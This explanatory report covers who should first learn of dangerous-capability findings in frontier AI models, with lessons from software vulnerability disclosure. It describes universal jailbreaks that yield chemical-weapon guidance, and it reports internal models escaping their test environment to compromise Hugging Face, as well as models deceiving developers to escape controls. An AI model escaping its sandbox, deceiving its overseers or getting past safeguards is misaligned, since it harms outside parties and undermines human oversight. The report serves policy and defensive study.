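# Who should learn first when testers find dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models

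## What do testers find, and who can be told?

AI companies, governments, contractors and independent researchers test advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. When a test reveals something serious, the tester has to decide whether to first tell the model's developer, a government, the defenders of whatever is at risk, or the public. The disclosure order is the sequence in which these parties learn of the finding. Software security researchers have debated a similar question for decades, but the customs for AI are recent and few.

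Suppose an outside researcher is testing a chatbot open to any subscriber and, after some effort, gets expert-level help with an attack on a water plant's control systems. She has no contract with the developer. She does not know whether anyone else has noticed, whether rival models would give the same help, or whether the advice would work on a real plant. She could write to the developer, call a government office or warn the water companies, and follow up later. She could also post what she has seen, but she could not take that back.

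### The terms

Her chatbot runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines the frontier loosely, as models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A legislature needs a definition that is easier to apply. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which measures the computation used in training and only indirectly what the model can do.

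A dangerous capability is a model ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and political strategy. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, gives narrower examples in its report on capability assessments: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

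Whether an ability is dangerous depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. If the researcher's water-plant advice is also in a published manual, the model has added little. California's law similarly leaves out of its definition of catastrophic risk any information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. A lone tester often finds uplift hard to judge because she sees what the model produced but not what a determined attacker could have found without it.

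Developers use safeguards to keep users from these capabilities, such as training a model to refuse or filtering requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

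### Four things that people confuse

A finding is a tester's evidence that a model has a dangerous capability or that its safeguards fail to contain one. People often confuse these two kinds of finding with each other, with incidents, and with ordinary software flaws. The distinctions matter because a different party can fix each problem.

| What the tester has | In the water-plant case | Who can put it right |
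|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | The model can plan a workable attack | The developer, by limiting access or retraining; plant operators, by hardening their systems |
| Safeguard failure | An ordinary subscriber can get the plan out of the model | The developer |
| Incident (harm or a near miss) | Someone tries the plan on a real plant | The operator and the authorities, then the developer |
| Software flaw in another product | The model discovers an unknown weakness in a controller | The maker of the controller |

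Developers usually assess capability and safeguards in two stages, according to a second report by Frontier Model Forum (2025), on third-party assessments. Government evaluators can skip the jailbreak because developers often give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The researcher with the chatbot has shown both a capability and a safeguard failure, though she may think of her result as only a jailbreak. If the developer blocks her prompts, the model still has the capability, and someone else who gets around the safeguards can use it. Other jailbreaks yield nothing beyond library material, so they show a safeguard failure but no dangerous capability.

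Incidents are different because something has already happened. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. Near misses are closely related, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary channels for most of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), arguing that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot.

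In California, too, most categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or other realised harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A capability finding alone therefore doesn't trigger an incident report. The water-plant case seems to fall outside the law for another reason too. The statute counts expert-level assistance only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a model that coaches a human attacker meets neither condition.

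Testing can itself cause an incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A capability finding that might have stayed private now involved an outside victim, who needed to be told.

The case in the last row of the table has also happened. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker or not yet fixed) during evaluation. OpenAI also gave the model its own top rating for dangerous cyber capability. One round of testing thus produced a finding about OpenAI's model and two flaws that somebody else had to repair. The US government has a separate channel for such flaws, a Treasury-led clearinghouse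 called Gold Eagle, but it would be the wrong place to report a finding about a model. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes Gold Eagle as coordinating scans and validating reported flaws. A month after the July launch, officials cut it back to sorting reports and removing duplicates, according to the firm's September briefing (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

### Who the testers are, and what binds them

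The developer's own staff have the deepest access and know the model best, but their employment terms, including any confidentiality agreements, limit what they can disclose. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover telling a newspaper. Because of how catastrophic risk is defined, it also might not cover an employee who reported the water-plant finding.

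Outside evaluators work under contract, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An evaluator's contract therefore largely determines what they may disclose. When the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI, the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues would narrow such redaction rights and let evaluators escalate serious or unresolved concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. They concede that this last step may be hard to secure while developers take part voluntarily.

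Bug-bounty participants, who report problems for a reward, sign different contracts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks as barring disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without consent, and describe similar terms at OpenAI. Both do this kind of testing and so have an interest in looser terms, but the wording they quote is clear enough. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is much more open, so a tester's freedom to speak can depend on which harm they test for. Anyone may submit to this channel without a confidentiality agreement, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

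Government institutes are bound by public law and by their agreements with developers. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release, according to NIST, the federal standards institute. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. The agreements also provide for work in classified settings, where secrecy rules restrict what evaluators can share.

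Rival companies can be testers too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Recipients may use the information only for defined safety and security purposes.

No employer or contract restricts whom independent researchers can inform, so they can tell more people than an employee can. Their freedom is still limited, because probing for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and legal protection for good-faith testing may not clearly apply to jailbreaks. No one has to listen to them, and they are less likely than an employee to be taken seriously.

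### What each recipient can do, and do wrong

Only the developer can change the model. If it hosts the model on its own servers, it can restrict users, tighten filters, and retrain or withdraw the model. It can also act quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one bug that METR found in its monitoring of internal AI agents.

The developer can also do nothing. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That is one case, told by the person with the grievance, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) finds that vendors differ widely in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities at all. A developer that grades the severity of reports on its own product has an incentive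 to rate them low, and a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it.

A government can look across the whole industry. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, suggests that officials could order tests of comparable models to see how widespread a capability is, use intelligence agencies to learn whether foreign groups are seeking it, compel outside companies to guard against misuse, and warn allies. These are large powers to use on an early and uncertain report. In June 2026 the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged narrow jailbreak. Governments also have aims besides safety, and an attack capability that alarms one agency may interest another. CAISI, as quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, says one purpose of its testing agreements is to get a clear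 view of "the state of international AI competition".

Defenders are the people who run or protect what the model could help attack: plant operators, security firms and, for biological risks, companies that synthesise DNA. They also include other AI developers whose models may share the weakness. The protections defenders put in place can outlast any fix to a single model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a fictional case in which a developer reports a leap in hacking ability partway through training, then works with federal agencies to find and patch holes in critical infrastructure. A year later, an adversary attacks with an equally able model and does little damage. This outcome depends on the strong assumption that operators patch in time. Defenders are also numerous, so briefing them widely makes leaks more likely, but a warning vague enough to be safe if leaked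 may not give them enough detail to act on.

Publication informs everyone else, including researchers who can check the claim, customers who can stop using the model, and legislators who can press a developer that hasn't acted on a report. But it also informs attackers, and the public may mistake a weakly supported claim for a proven one or tire of warnings when no harm follows.

Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports along by default, although 8 of the 12 reporting systems in their survey do some coordination with other organisations. The choice of whom to tell first therefore matters more, because the first party to hear may be the only one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen affected organisations. Developers' promises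 to governments are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that will "aim to share relevant information" with authorities about an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and gives it half marks for vagueness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for mechanisms to route reports between organisations because models from different developers may share a vulnerability.

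### Timing, layers and three risks

"First" can mean an hour ahead or half a year ahead. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Software researchers have traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months, agreeing to keep a flaw confidential while the maker prepares a fix. Whom a tester tells first matters little if the developer and a government both hear the same day, but it matters much more if the government hears only after a three-month embargo.

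She can also divide the finding into three parts: that a dangerous capability exists, how severe it is, and how to reproduce it. The developer cannot test a fix without knowing how to reproduce the capability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that Google's in-product reporting lets users flag a bad answer but gives them no way to describe the jailbreak behind it. Water companies need to know which systems are exposed and how badly, but they don't need the prompts. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure about an outside assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary of the results, and a detailed report with the evidence.

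Disclosing that a capability exists while withholding the method is of limited help. Attackers who learn that the capability exists know where to look, and if the model is open to any subscriber, they already have access to it. Withholding the method also means that recipients who are told only that a finding is severe can't check the claim.

Overreaction is one of three risks that follow from these choices. It means a response out of proportion to the risk that the finding showed, judged by what could be known at the time. Withdrawing a model that later proves harmless may therefore have been reasonable. Governments, developers and the public can all overreact.

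Leaks give the finding or the method to people who would misuse it. They can come from theft, carelessness or the testers themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that finders without a trusted channel may publish too early. More secrecy therefore does not always reduce leaks.

Delayed fixes leave people exposed to a danger that someone already knows about. The developer has to repair the model's safeguards, and defenders have to protect the systems an attacker would target, which can take until long after the developer has finished. If the researcher sends everything only to the developer, the method will probably stay secret and no official will rush to shut down the service, but the water companies may never hear about the danger.

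## Why does software security usually tell the maker first?

Today, someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the company or volunteers who make it, keeps quiet while they work on a fix, and publishes afterwards. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders tell the maker first because normally nobody else can write the fix, and because attackers can use a published flaw until users install the fix. But makers have often done nothing during the quiet period, so many finders set a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists.

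### From full disclosure to a deadline

In 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. The US government responded that year by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), according to *CERT's Current Process*, a chapter of *Gray Hat Hacking*. CERT/CC was the first official go-between for researchers and software makers. Researchers could report a flaw to CERT/CC, which contacted the maker and generally published an advisory once a fix was ready. If the maker never produced a fix, users might never hear of the flaw.

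Researchers who had lost patience with this arrangement turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Its policy was to publish flaws regardless of how the maker responded, and by May 1995 it had 2,500 subscribers. The security technologist Schneier (2025) recalls in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* that supporters of this "full disclosure" argued companies would not repair insecure software unless someone embarrassed them, while the companies replied that publication led to attacks on systems nobody had yet patched. Publishing also helped hackers come to be seen as employable experts, according to *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers in the 1990s.

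Two compromises appeared in 2000. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which gave a maker five working days to reply to a report. A maker that stayed in touch and gave good reasons could have more time, but if it went silent, the finder should publish. CERT/CC then announced that from 9 October it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, with or without a patch. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) allowed earlier or later publication in special cases, such as active attacks, an especially serious threat or a flaw that could only be fixed by changing a technical standard. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (ZDNet UK, 2000) reported that CERT/CC would still not publish code for exploiting the flaws, and quoted Hernan as saying that the industry was "moving away from polar extremes". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still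 has the 45-day rule.

The quarrel over disclosure continued for some years. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping people write recent worms. In July 2002 a member of the research group SNOSoft posted an exploit for Hewlett-Packard's Tru64 Unix system to Bugtraq, many months after the group had reported the flaw. A Hewlett-Packard vice president demanded that SNOSoft help remove the exploit from the web and threatened legal action. This account comes from *Responsible vs Irresponsible Disclosure* by Netragard, a security firm with roots in SNOSoft, but the letter it quotes is clear. Hewlett-Packard backed down within days.

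The compromise became an international standard. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, describes how makers should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories about them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what the maker does internally between those two steps. ISO/IEC 29147 leaves the parties to agree on the length of the embargo, even though they are more likely to disagree about that than about anything else.

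### How a deadline puts pressure on the maker

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, including Google's own. By then, Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's disclosure FAQ (2019). The team now gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw.

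Suppose Project Zero finds a flaw in a phone's video player and reports it on 1 March. The maker gets the full technical details, with a notice that the deadline is 30 May. What follows depends on the maker:

- If it releases a fix on 1 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 1 May, which gives users 30 days to install the update.
- If it needs slightly longer and commits to a fix by 13 June, it can have 14 days' grace. The details still come out by 29 June.
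- If it has no fix ready and cannot promise one within the grace period, Project Zero publishes on 30 May anyway.
- If it declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes without waiting for the deadline.

A flaw that attackers are already using has a deadline of seven days.

Without a deadline, a maker that is slow to fix a flaw loses very little. Its customers suffer any attacks, and they can't tell how long the maker has known about the problem. Meanwhile, its programmers can work on features that sell. With a deadline, the maker knows the day customers, journalists and attackers will learn of the flaw, and can avoid most of the damage by releasing a fix before then. The threat of publication works only if makers believe it, so Project Zero applies the same rule to everyone. It lists only 10 exceptions among 2,103 cases.

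Makers usually meet the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week grace period, leaving 60 that became public without a patch. About one fix in eight arrived during the grace period, which suggests that some makers plan their work around the last possible date. These figures have no comparison group, though, and few researchers have Google's influence. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of reports that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

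Project Zero had to publish the 60 unpatched flaws to keep the threat credible. It argues that this made little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reasoning is that a typical report describes only one of the flaws that a working attack needs, and a group skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another way in. This seems reasonable for 2019, but it depends on the remaining work being hard, so an AI model that can do that work easily would weaken the argument.

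Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the maker. It declines by default when organisations that use the affected product ask for an early copy of a report, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. By this reasoning, defenders who cannot write the fix should wait to be told.

### What the economists found

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice of deadline as a game. A planner acting for society, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep a flaw secret. The maker then chooses when to release a patch. Working faster costs the maker more, and working slower exposes users to attack, but the maker bears only part of the users' losses. In simplified form, if the patch arrives at time *t* and the planner publishes at time *T*, the two sides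 want to minimise different sums:

- the maker's cost is *C(t) + λL(t, T)*
- society's cost is *C(t) + L(t, T)*

Here *C* is the cost of developing the patch, *L* is the users' expected loss, and *λ* is the share of that loss that falls on the maker, through lost sales or a damaged reputation. Because *λ* is less than one, the maker typically patches later than would be best for society. Publication makes each day of delay more harmful to users, and so more expensive for the maker. The planner can therefore get the maker to patch sooner by shortening the secret period.

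An example with invented numbers shows how a publication deadline can push a software maker to patch a flaw. Suppose each day of delay saves the maker $10,000 in development costs. While the flaw is secret, users lose $20,000 a day to attackers who found it on their own. After publication, they lose $200,000 a day. The maker bears a tenth of these losses. Before publication, delay costs it $2,000 a day and saves it $10,000, so it waits. After publication, delay would cost it $20,000 a day, more than the $10,000 it saves, so it aims to have the patch ready by the deadline.

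If the maker needs at least 60 days to write the fix, users lose $1.8 million under a 90-day deadline and $1.2 million under a 60-day deadline. Under a 45-day deadline, they lose $3.9 million because the maker can't finish in time and they face 15 days of open attack. A good deadline is therefore about the shortest the maker can meet, but the planner often doesn't know how long the maker needs.

The model explains why a planner might want a deadline, but it can't be used to choose between 45 and 90 days without estimates of losses that nobody measures well. The paper found that extra time does not always produce a better patch, which weakens the makers' usual case for longer embargoes. It also found that workarounds, such as switching off the faulty feature, give the planner more leverage over the maker, so the planner should shorten the secret period when users have a workaround.

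Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, then tested whether disclosure speeds up patches. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq at the time, and estimated the chance at any given moment that a maker that had not yet released a patch would do so. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Makers of open-source software patched faster than makers of closed software, and makers generally responded faster to severe flaws.

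Flaws were not randomly assigned to private or public disclosure, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusted for differences between the two groups. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed the project's data from 2001 to 2003 and found the opposite pattern in the raw figures: publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. According to the blogger, this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity, the post concludes that private disclosure lengthens the wait for a patch by about 35 percent, or 63 percent in a later version.

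Those percentages deserve little trust. The first model fits the data poorly, as the blogger says, and its printed output seems to contradict the conclusion. In this type of model a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficients for private disclosure are positive on average. The blogger either described the variable backwards or misread the result. The point about severity still holds, and it makes any simple comparison of public and private reports unreliable.

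Even if the original estimate is right, it covers only the release of patches, not how many users installed them or how many attacks they prevented. It also doesn't show how makers behave when they expect permanent secrecy, because the makers CERT/CC contacted after October 2000 knew that publication was coming.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham studied attacks using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as they explain in an article for LSE Business Review. The firms were clients of one US security provider, and the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya. The researchers matched the alerts to a national database of flaws, then compared flaws that finders had published at once with flaws that had gone first to the maker or a security company.

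Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk of a first attack on firms that had not yet been attacked. The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended earlier. They attribute the earlier ending to defenders putting protections in place sooner, so they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), based on the same number of clients, found slightly fewer attacks in total under immediate disclosure. The evidence for an effect on timing therefore looks stronger than the evidence for an effect on volume.

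An alert shows that someone tried an attack, but gives little information about the damage. Detection systems of that period mostly recognised attacks that somebody had already described, so the log probably misses many attacks on flaws that were still secret. That would make limited disclosure look more effective than it was. As in the patch study, the finders also chose which flaws to publish at once, so those flaws may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes of disclosure, so their results don't show what happens when a deadline moves from 90 days to 45.

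All this evidence is at least 15 years old, from a time when people found the flaws and users often installed patches by hand. It supports the modest conclusion that companies fix flaws faster when they expect publicity, and that publicizing a flaw early brings attacks sooner. A private report with a deadline is a sensible response to both, though none of the studies tested it against the alternatives.

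### Meltdown and Spectre

The custom assumes that there is one maker and that it can write the fix alone. Neither was true of Meltdown and Spectre, two related flaws in the design of computer processors. Both allowed a program to read data that the processor should have kept from it, such as another program's passwords. Meltdown mainly affected Intel chips. Spectre affected chips made by Intel and AMD and chips based on Arm's designs, and so most of the world's computers and phones. Most of the early fixes had to come from the companies that write operating systems and browsers or run cloud services.

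Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the three chip companies on 1 June 2017. Academic teams found them independently within months, so secrecy was already incomplete. The 90-day deadline fell at the end of August, but Google extended it. Project Zero lists the total as 216 days, the longest of its exceptions. The companies agreed to publish together on 9 January 2018.

As the group grew, someone had to decide who belonged in it. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers learned early because they had work to do. Many smaller cloud companies learned only when the public did. So did the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, who had to start fixing the flaw when attackers could already read about it.

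The US government was also outside the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told any US agency, and that the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel said it had meant to brief the government before the planned disclosure date, and told Congress it had seen no sign of anyone using the flaws. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson said the Chinese government had very likely known about them before Washington did. No public evidence shows that China used the information.

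Intel's choice made sense for a company trying to get patches out. Lenovo makes a large share of the world's computers and Alibaba runs one of the world's largest clouds, so both had updates to prepare. The Department of Homeland Security had nothing to contribute to the repair, but it was responsible for protecting many government computers and could have used the time to plan. The senators judged Intel's list by who was exposed and which foreign state might find out. They said less about the opposite worry, that a government told early might keep a flaw secret for its own spies to use.

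The embargo broke six days early because outsiders could see the repair work. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 they began rushing through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of other programs. Outsiders noticed that the change slowed computers down and that nobody would properly explain the hurry. In late December an AMD engineer posted a note saying that the company's chips did not need the change, and his reason pointed to the kind of flaw involved. The Register, a technology news site, published the outline on 2 January, and Google and the other finders released the details the next day. Project Zero considers a public change to source code to be disclosure in most cases, even if nobody labels it a security fix.

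Even after seven months of preparation, the release had problems. Microsoft had to suspend its update for some AMD machines because it stopped them from starting, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it caused unexpected reboots. CERT/CC, which had received no advance notice, at first advised people to replace the affected processors, but soon recommended software updates instead. An early warning would probably have prevented this overreaction, though one more organisation would then have known a secret that was already hard to keep.

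### The strain on embargoes since 2025

Even when a maker fixes a flaw in time, users may wait much longer for the fix. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes how this happens when a chip company repairs its driver software but the phone manufacturers that use the driver have not yet included the repair in their own updates. The chip company has met the deadline, but the phones remain open to attack, and the manufacturers may not know that a repair exists.

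Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has therefore published a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, while the technical details stay private as before. Willis calls this an alert and says it gives attackers no blueprint, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. He accepts that it will bring unwelcome attention to makers whose products nobody else builds on. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

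The trial tests, in practice, telling the public that a danger exists while telling only the maker how it works. It was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws in Apple's software that the team had reported on 30 October. A notice that names only "macOS" gives an attacker almost no help in finding the flaw, but naming a small program narrows the search much more, especially if the attacker can have an AI model read all the code.

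AI has also increased the number of reports. Jeremy Stanley maintains large open-source projects and coordinates their security reports, which stay private for at most 90 days. In Stanley (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a public mailing list in April 2026, he writes that the teams are "bursting at the seams" and that handling so many reports in private leads to more accidental breaks of embargoes, before a fix is ready or before the companies that distribute the software have had enough warning. To keep up, developers paste confidential reports into public AI services, which reveals the flaws to another company.

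Stanley was considering making some reports public as soon as they arrived. More volunteers could then help fix the flaws. Little would be lost if other people were finding the same flaws with the same AI models and not telling anyone, because an embargo protects users only from people who don't already know about a flaw. Project Zero had long made a similar point about human attackers, who often find the same flaws that researchers report.

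His colleagues gave him three reasons to keep the embargoes. Some AI companies promise in their business contracts that what a customer types will not reach the model's other users. New data takes around six months to appear in a public model, which is longer than the embargo lasts. And searching for flaws with AI is slow and expensive, so one person's success doesn't mean that everyone else will soon have the same result. The first two reasons are about whether an AI service will leak the report. Only the third is about whether strangers will find the flaw themselves, and it gets weaker as AI gets cheaper.

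In older attack data, Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure sped up attacks most when researchers were reporting many flaws, and they suggested that attackers may take advantage of overstretched defenders. Publishing at once may therefore be especially risky during a flood of reports. Another participant in the discussion, Lucas Holt, asked anyone who does go public to have their AI supply a possible patch as well, which would at least spare the maintainers some work. Stanley decided to keep reminding his colleagues, for the time being, to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary and to be careful about which AI services they use during one.

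OpenAI, by contrast, sets no deadline by default for the flaws that its own systems find in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) commits the company to report privately first, though it keeps the right to publish, for example when the public interest calls for it. OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which makers may need longer to repair properly. The policy gives time to a volunteer who receives 50 reports in a week, when a uniform 90-day limit could make details public before anyone had time to fix the flaws. But Google's researchers used open-ended timelines for more than ten years and gave them up because too many makers didn't act on the reports. OpenAI's policy gives companies little reason to hurry if they could fix a flaw but would rather not.

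## How does the US government decide whether to disclose software flaws it knows about?

When a US agency learns of a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments, terrorists or criminals. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" are the stakes that different agencies have in the outcome. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may want to keep quiet about a flaw in a router that the Department of Energy uses in its laboratories. A board of officials weighs these interests almost entirely in secret, starting from a presumption in favour of disclosure.

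### Why a government might keep a flaw

People who find software flaws often disagree with the software's makers about how long a fix should take, but both expect one eventually. A government that is using a flaw would prefer that it never be fixed, and it faces no deadline for making the flaw public.

The government also has good reasons to disclose a flaw. In his 2014 statement *Heartbleed*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, pointed out that the American economy and military depend on the same internet as everyone else. He added, however, that intelligence gathered through a flaw might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American inventions, or uncover more dangerous flaws that hackers are already using. Rob Joyce, who held the same post under President Trump, made a similar case in 2017. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*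 (2017) quotes him on the need to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked."

There are usually reasons both to disclose a flaw and to keep it secret, because friends and enemies buy the same software. If the NSA keeps a Windows flaw secret so it can spy on a foreign ministry, an Ohio hospital that uses Windows stays vulnerable too.

### How the process became public

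The VEP grew out of a cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. A group of agencies finished the founding document in February 2010 and classified it. Most agencies ignored it for the next few years. Daniel told the newsletter Zero Day that the NSA reviewed its own discoveries internally but did not bring them to the National Security Council, where other agencies could have objected (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

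In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this, and to support the denial it revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". In his statement on 28 April, Daniel repeated the denial, said that the White House had "re-invigorated" the policy that spring, and listed nine questions he would ask any agency that wanted to keep a flaw. Jack Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called the statement admirable for explaining what was at stake.

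Daniel had still not released the policy itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 6 May 2014 and sued on 1 July. The government handed over a largely unredacted copy in January 2016. By then the policy was the only document still in dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016). The judge let the government keep the remaining redactions.

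EFF noticed that none of the documents it obtained seemed to be newer than 2010, although the White House claimed to have revived the policy in 2014. Officials may have changed their practices without writing anything new, but the public had no evidence of this beyond their statements.

Meanwhile, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals and foreign states used some of them in worldwide attacks in 2017. On 15 November that year, the White House published a new charter for the VEP. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to demands for openness after the leaks.

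### The procedure under the 2017 charter

The charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. Unlike the laws of some other countries, it does not require companies to report the flaws they find. Officials wrote it for flaws that a maker can patch, which leaves open whether it would suit the capabilities of an AI model.

Suppose that an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular office router, and the agency submits it on Monday 2 March.

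1. The NSA sends the VEP secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or to restrict it, meaning keep it secret.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, so they hear by Tuesday 3 March.
3. Any agency with a stake has five business days, until 10 March, to agree or object.
4. If the Department of Energy objects, it has seven business days to discuss the matter with the NSA and the secretariat. That takes them to 19 March.
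5. If they still disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't.
6. An agency with a stake that loses the vote can contest the result. The dispute then moves into the National Security Council's normal system for settling arguments between departments, which can in principle reach the president.
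7. If the final decision is to disclose, the NSA tells the router's maker, within seven business days when possible. If the maker is too slow to act, the government can take other steps to protect users.
8. If the decision is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year until the government discloses it or somebody else makes it public or fixes it.

According to Zero Day, a case reopens immediately if there is evidence that criminals or a foreign state are using a restricted flaw, and members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

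Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The Justice seat includes the FBI, and the Defense seat includes the NSA and US Cyber Command. The president's cybersecurity coordinator, or that official's successor, directs the process, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

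The board can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can send selected organisations advice on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, warn allied governments through classified channels, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the software's maker indirectly, though the charter does not explain how.

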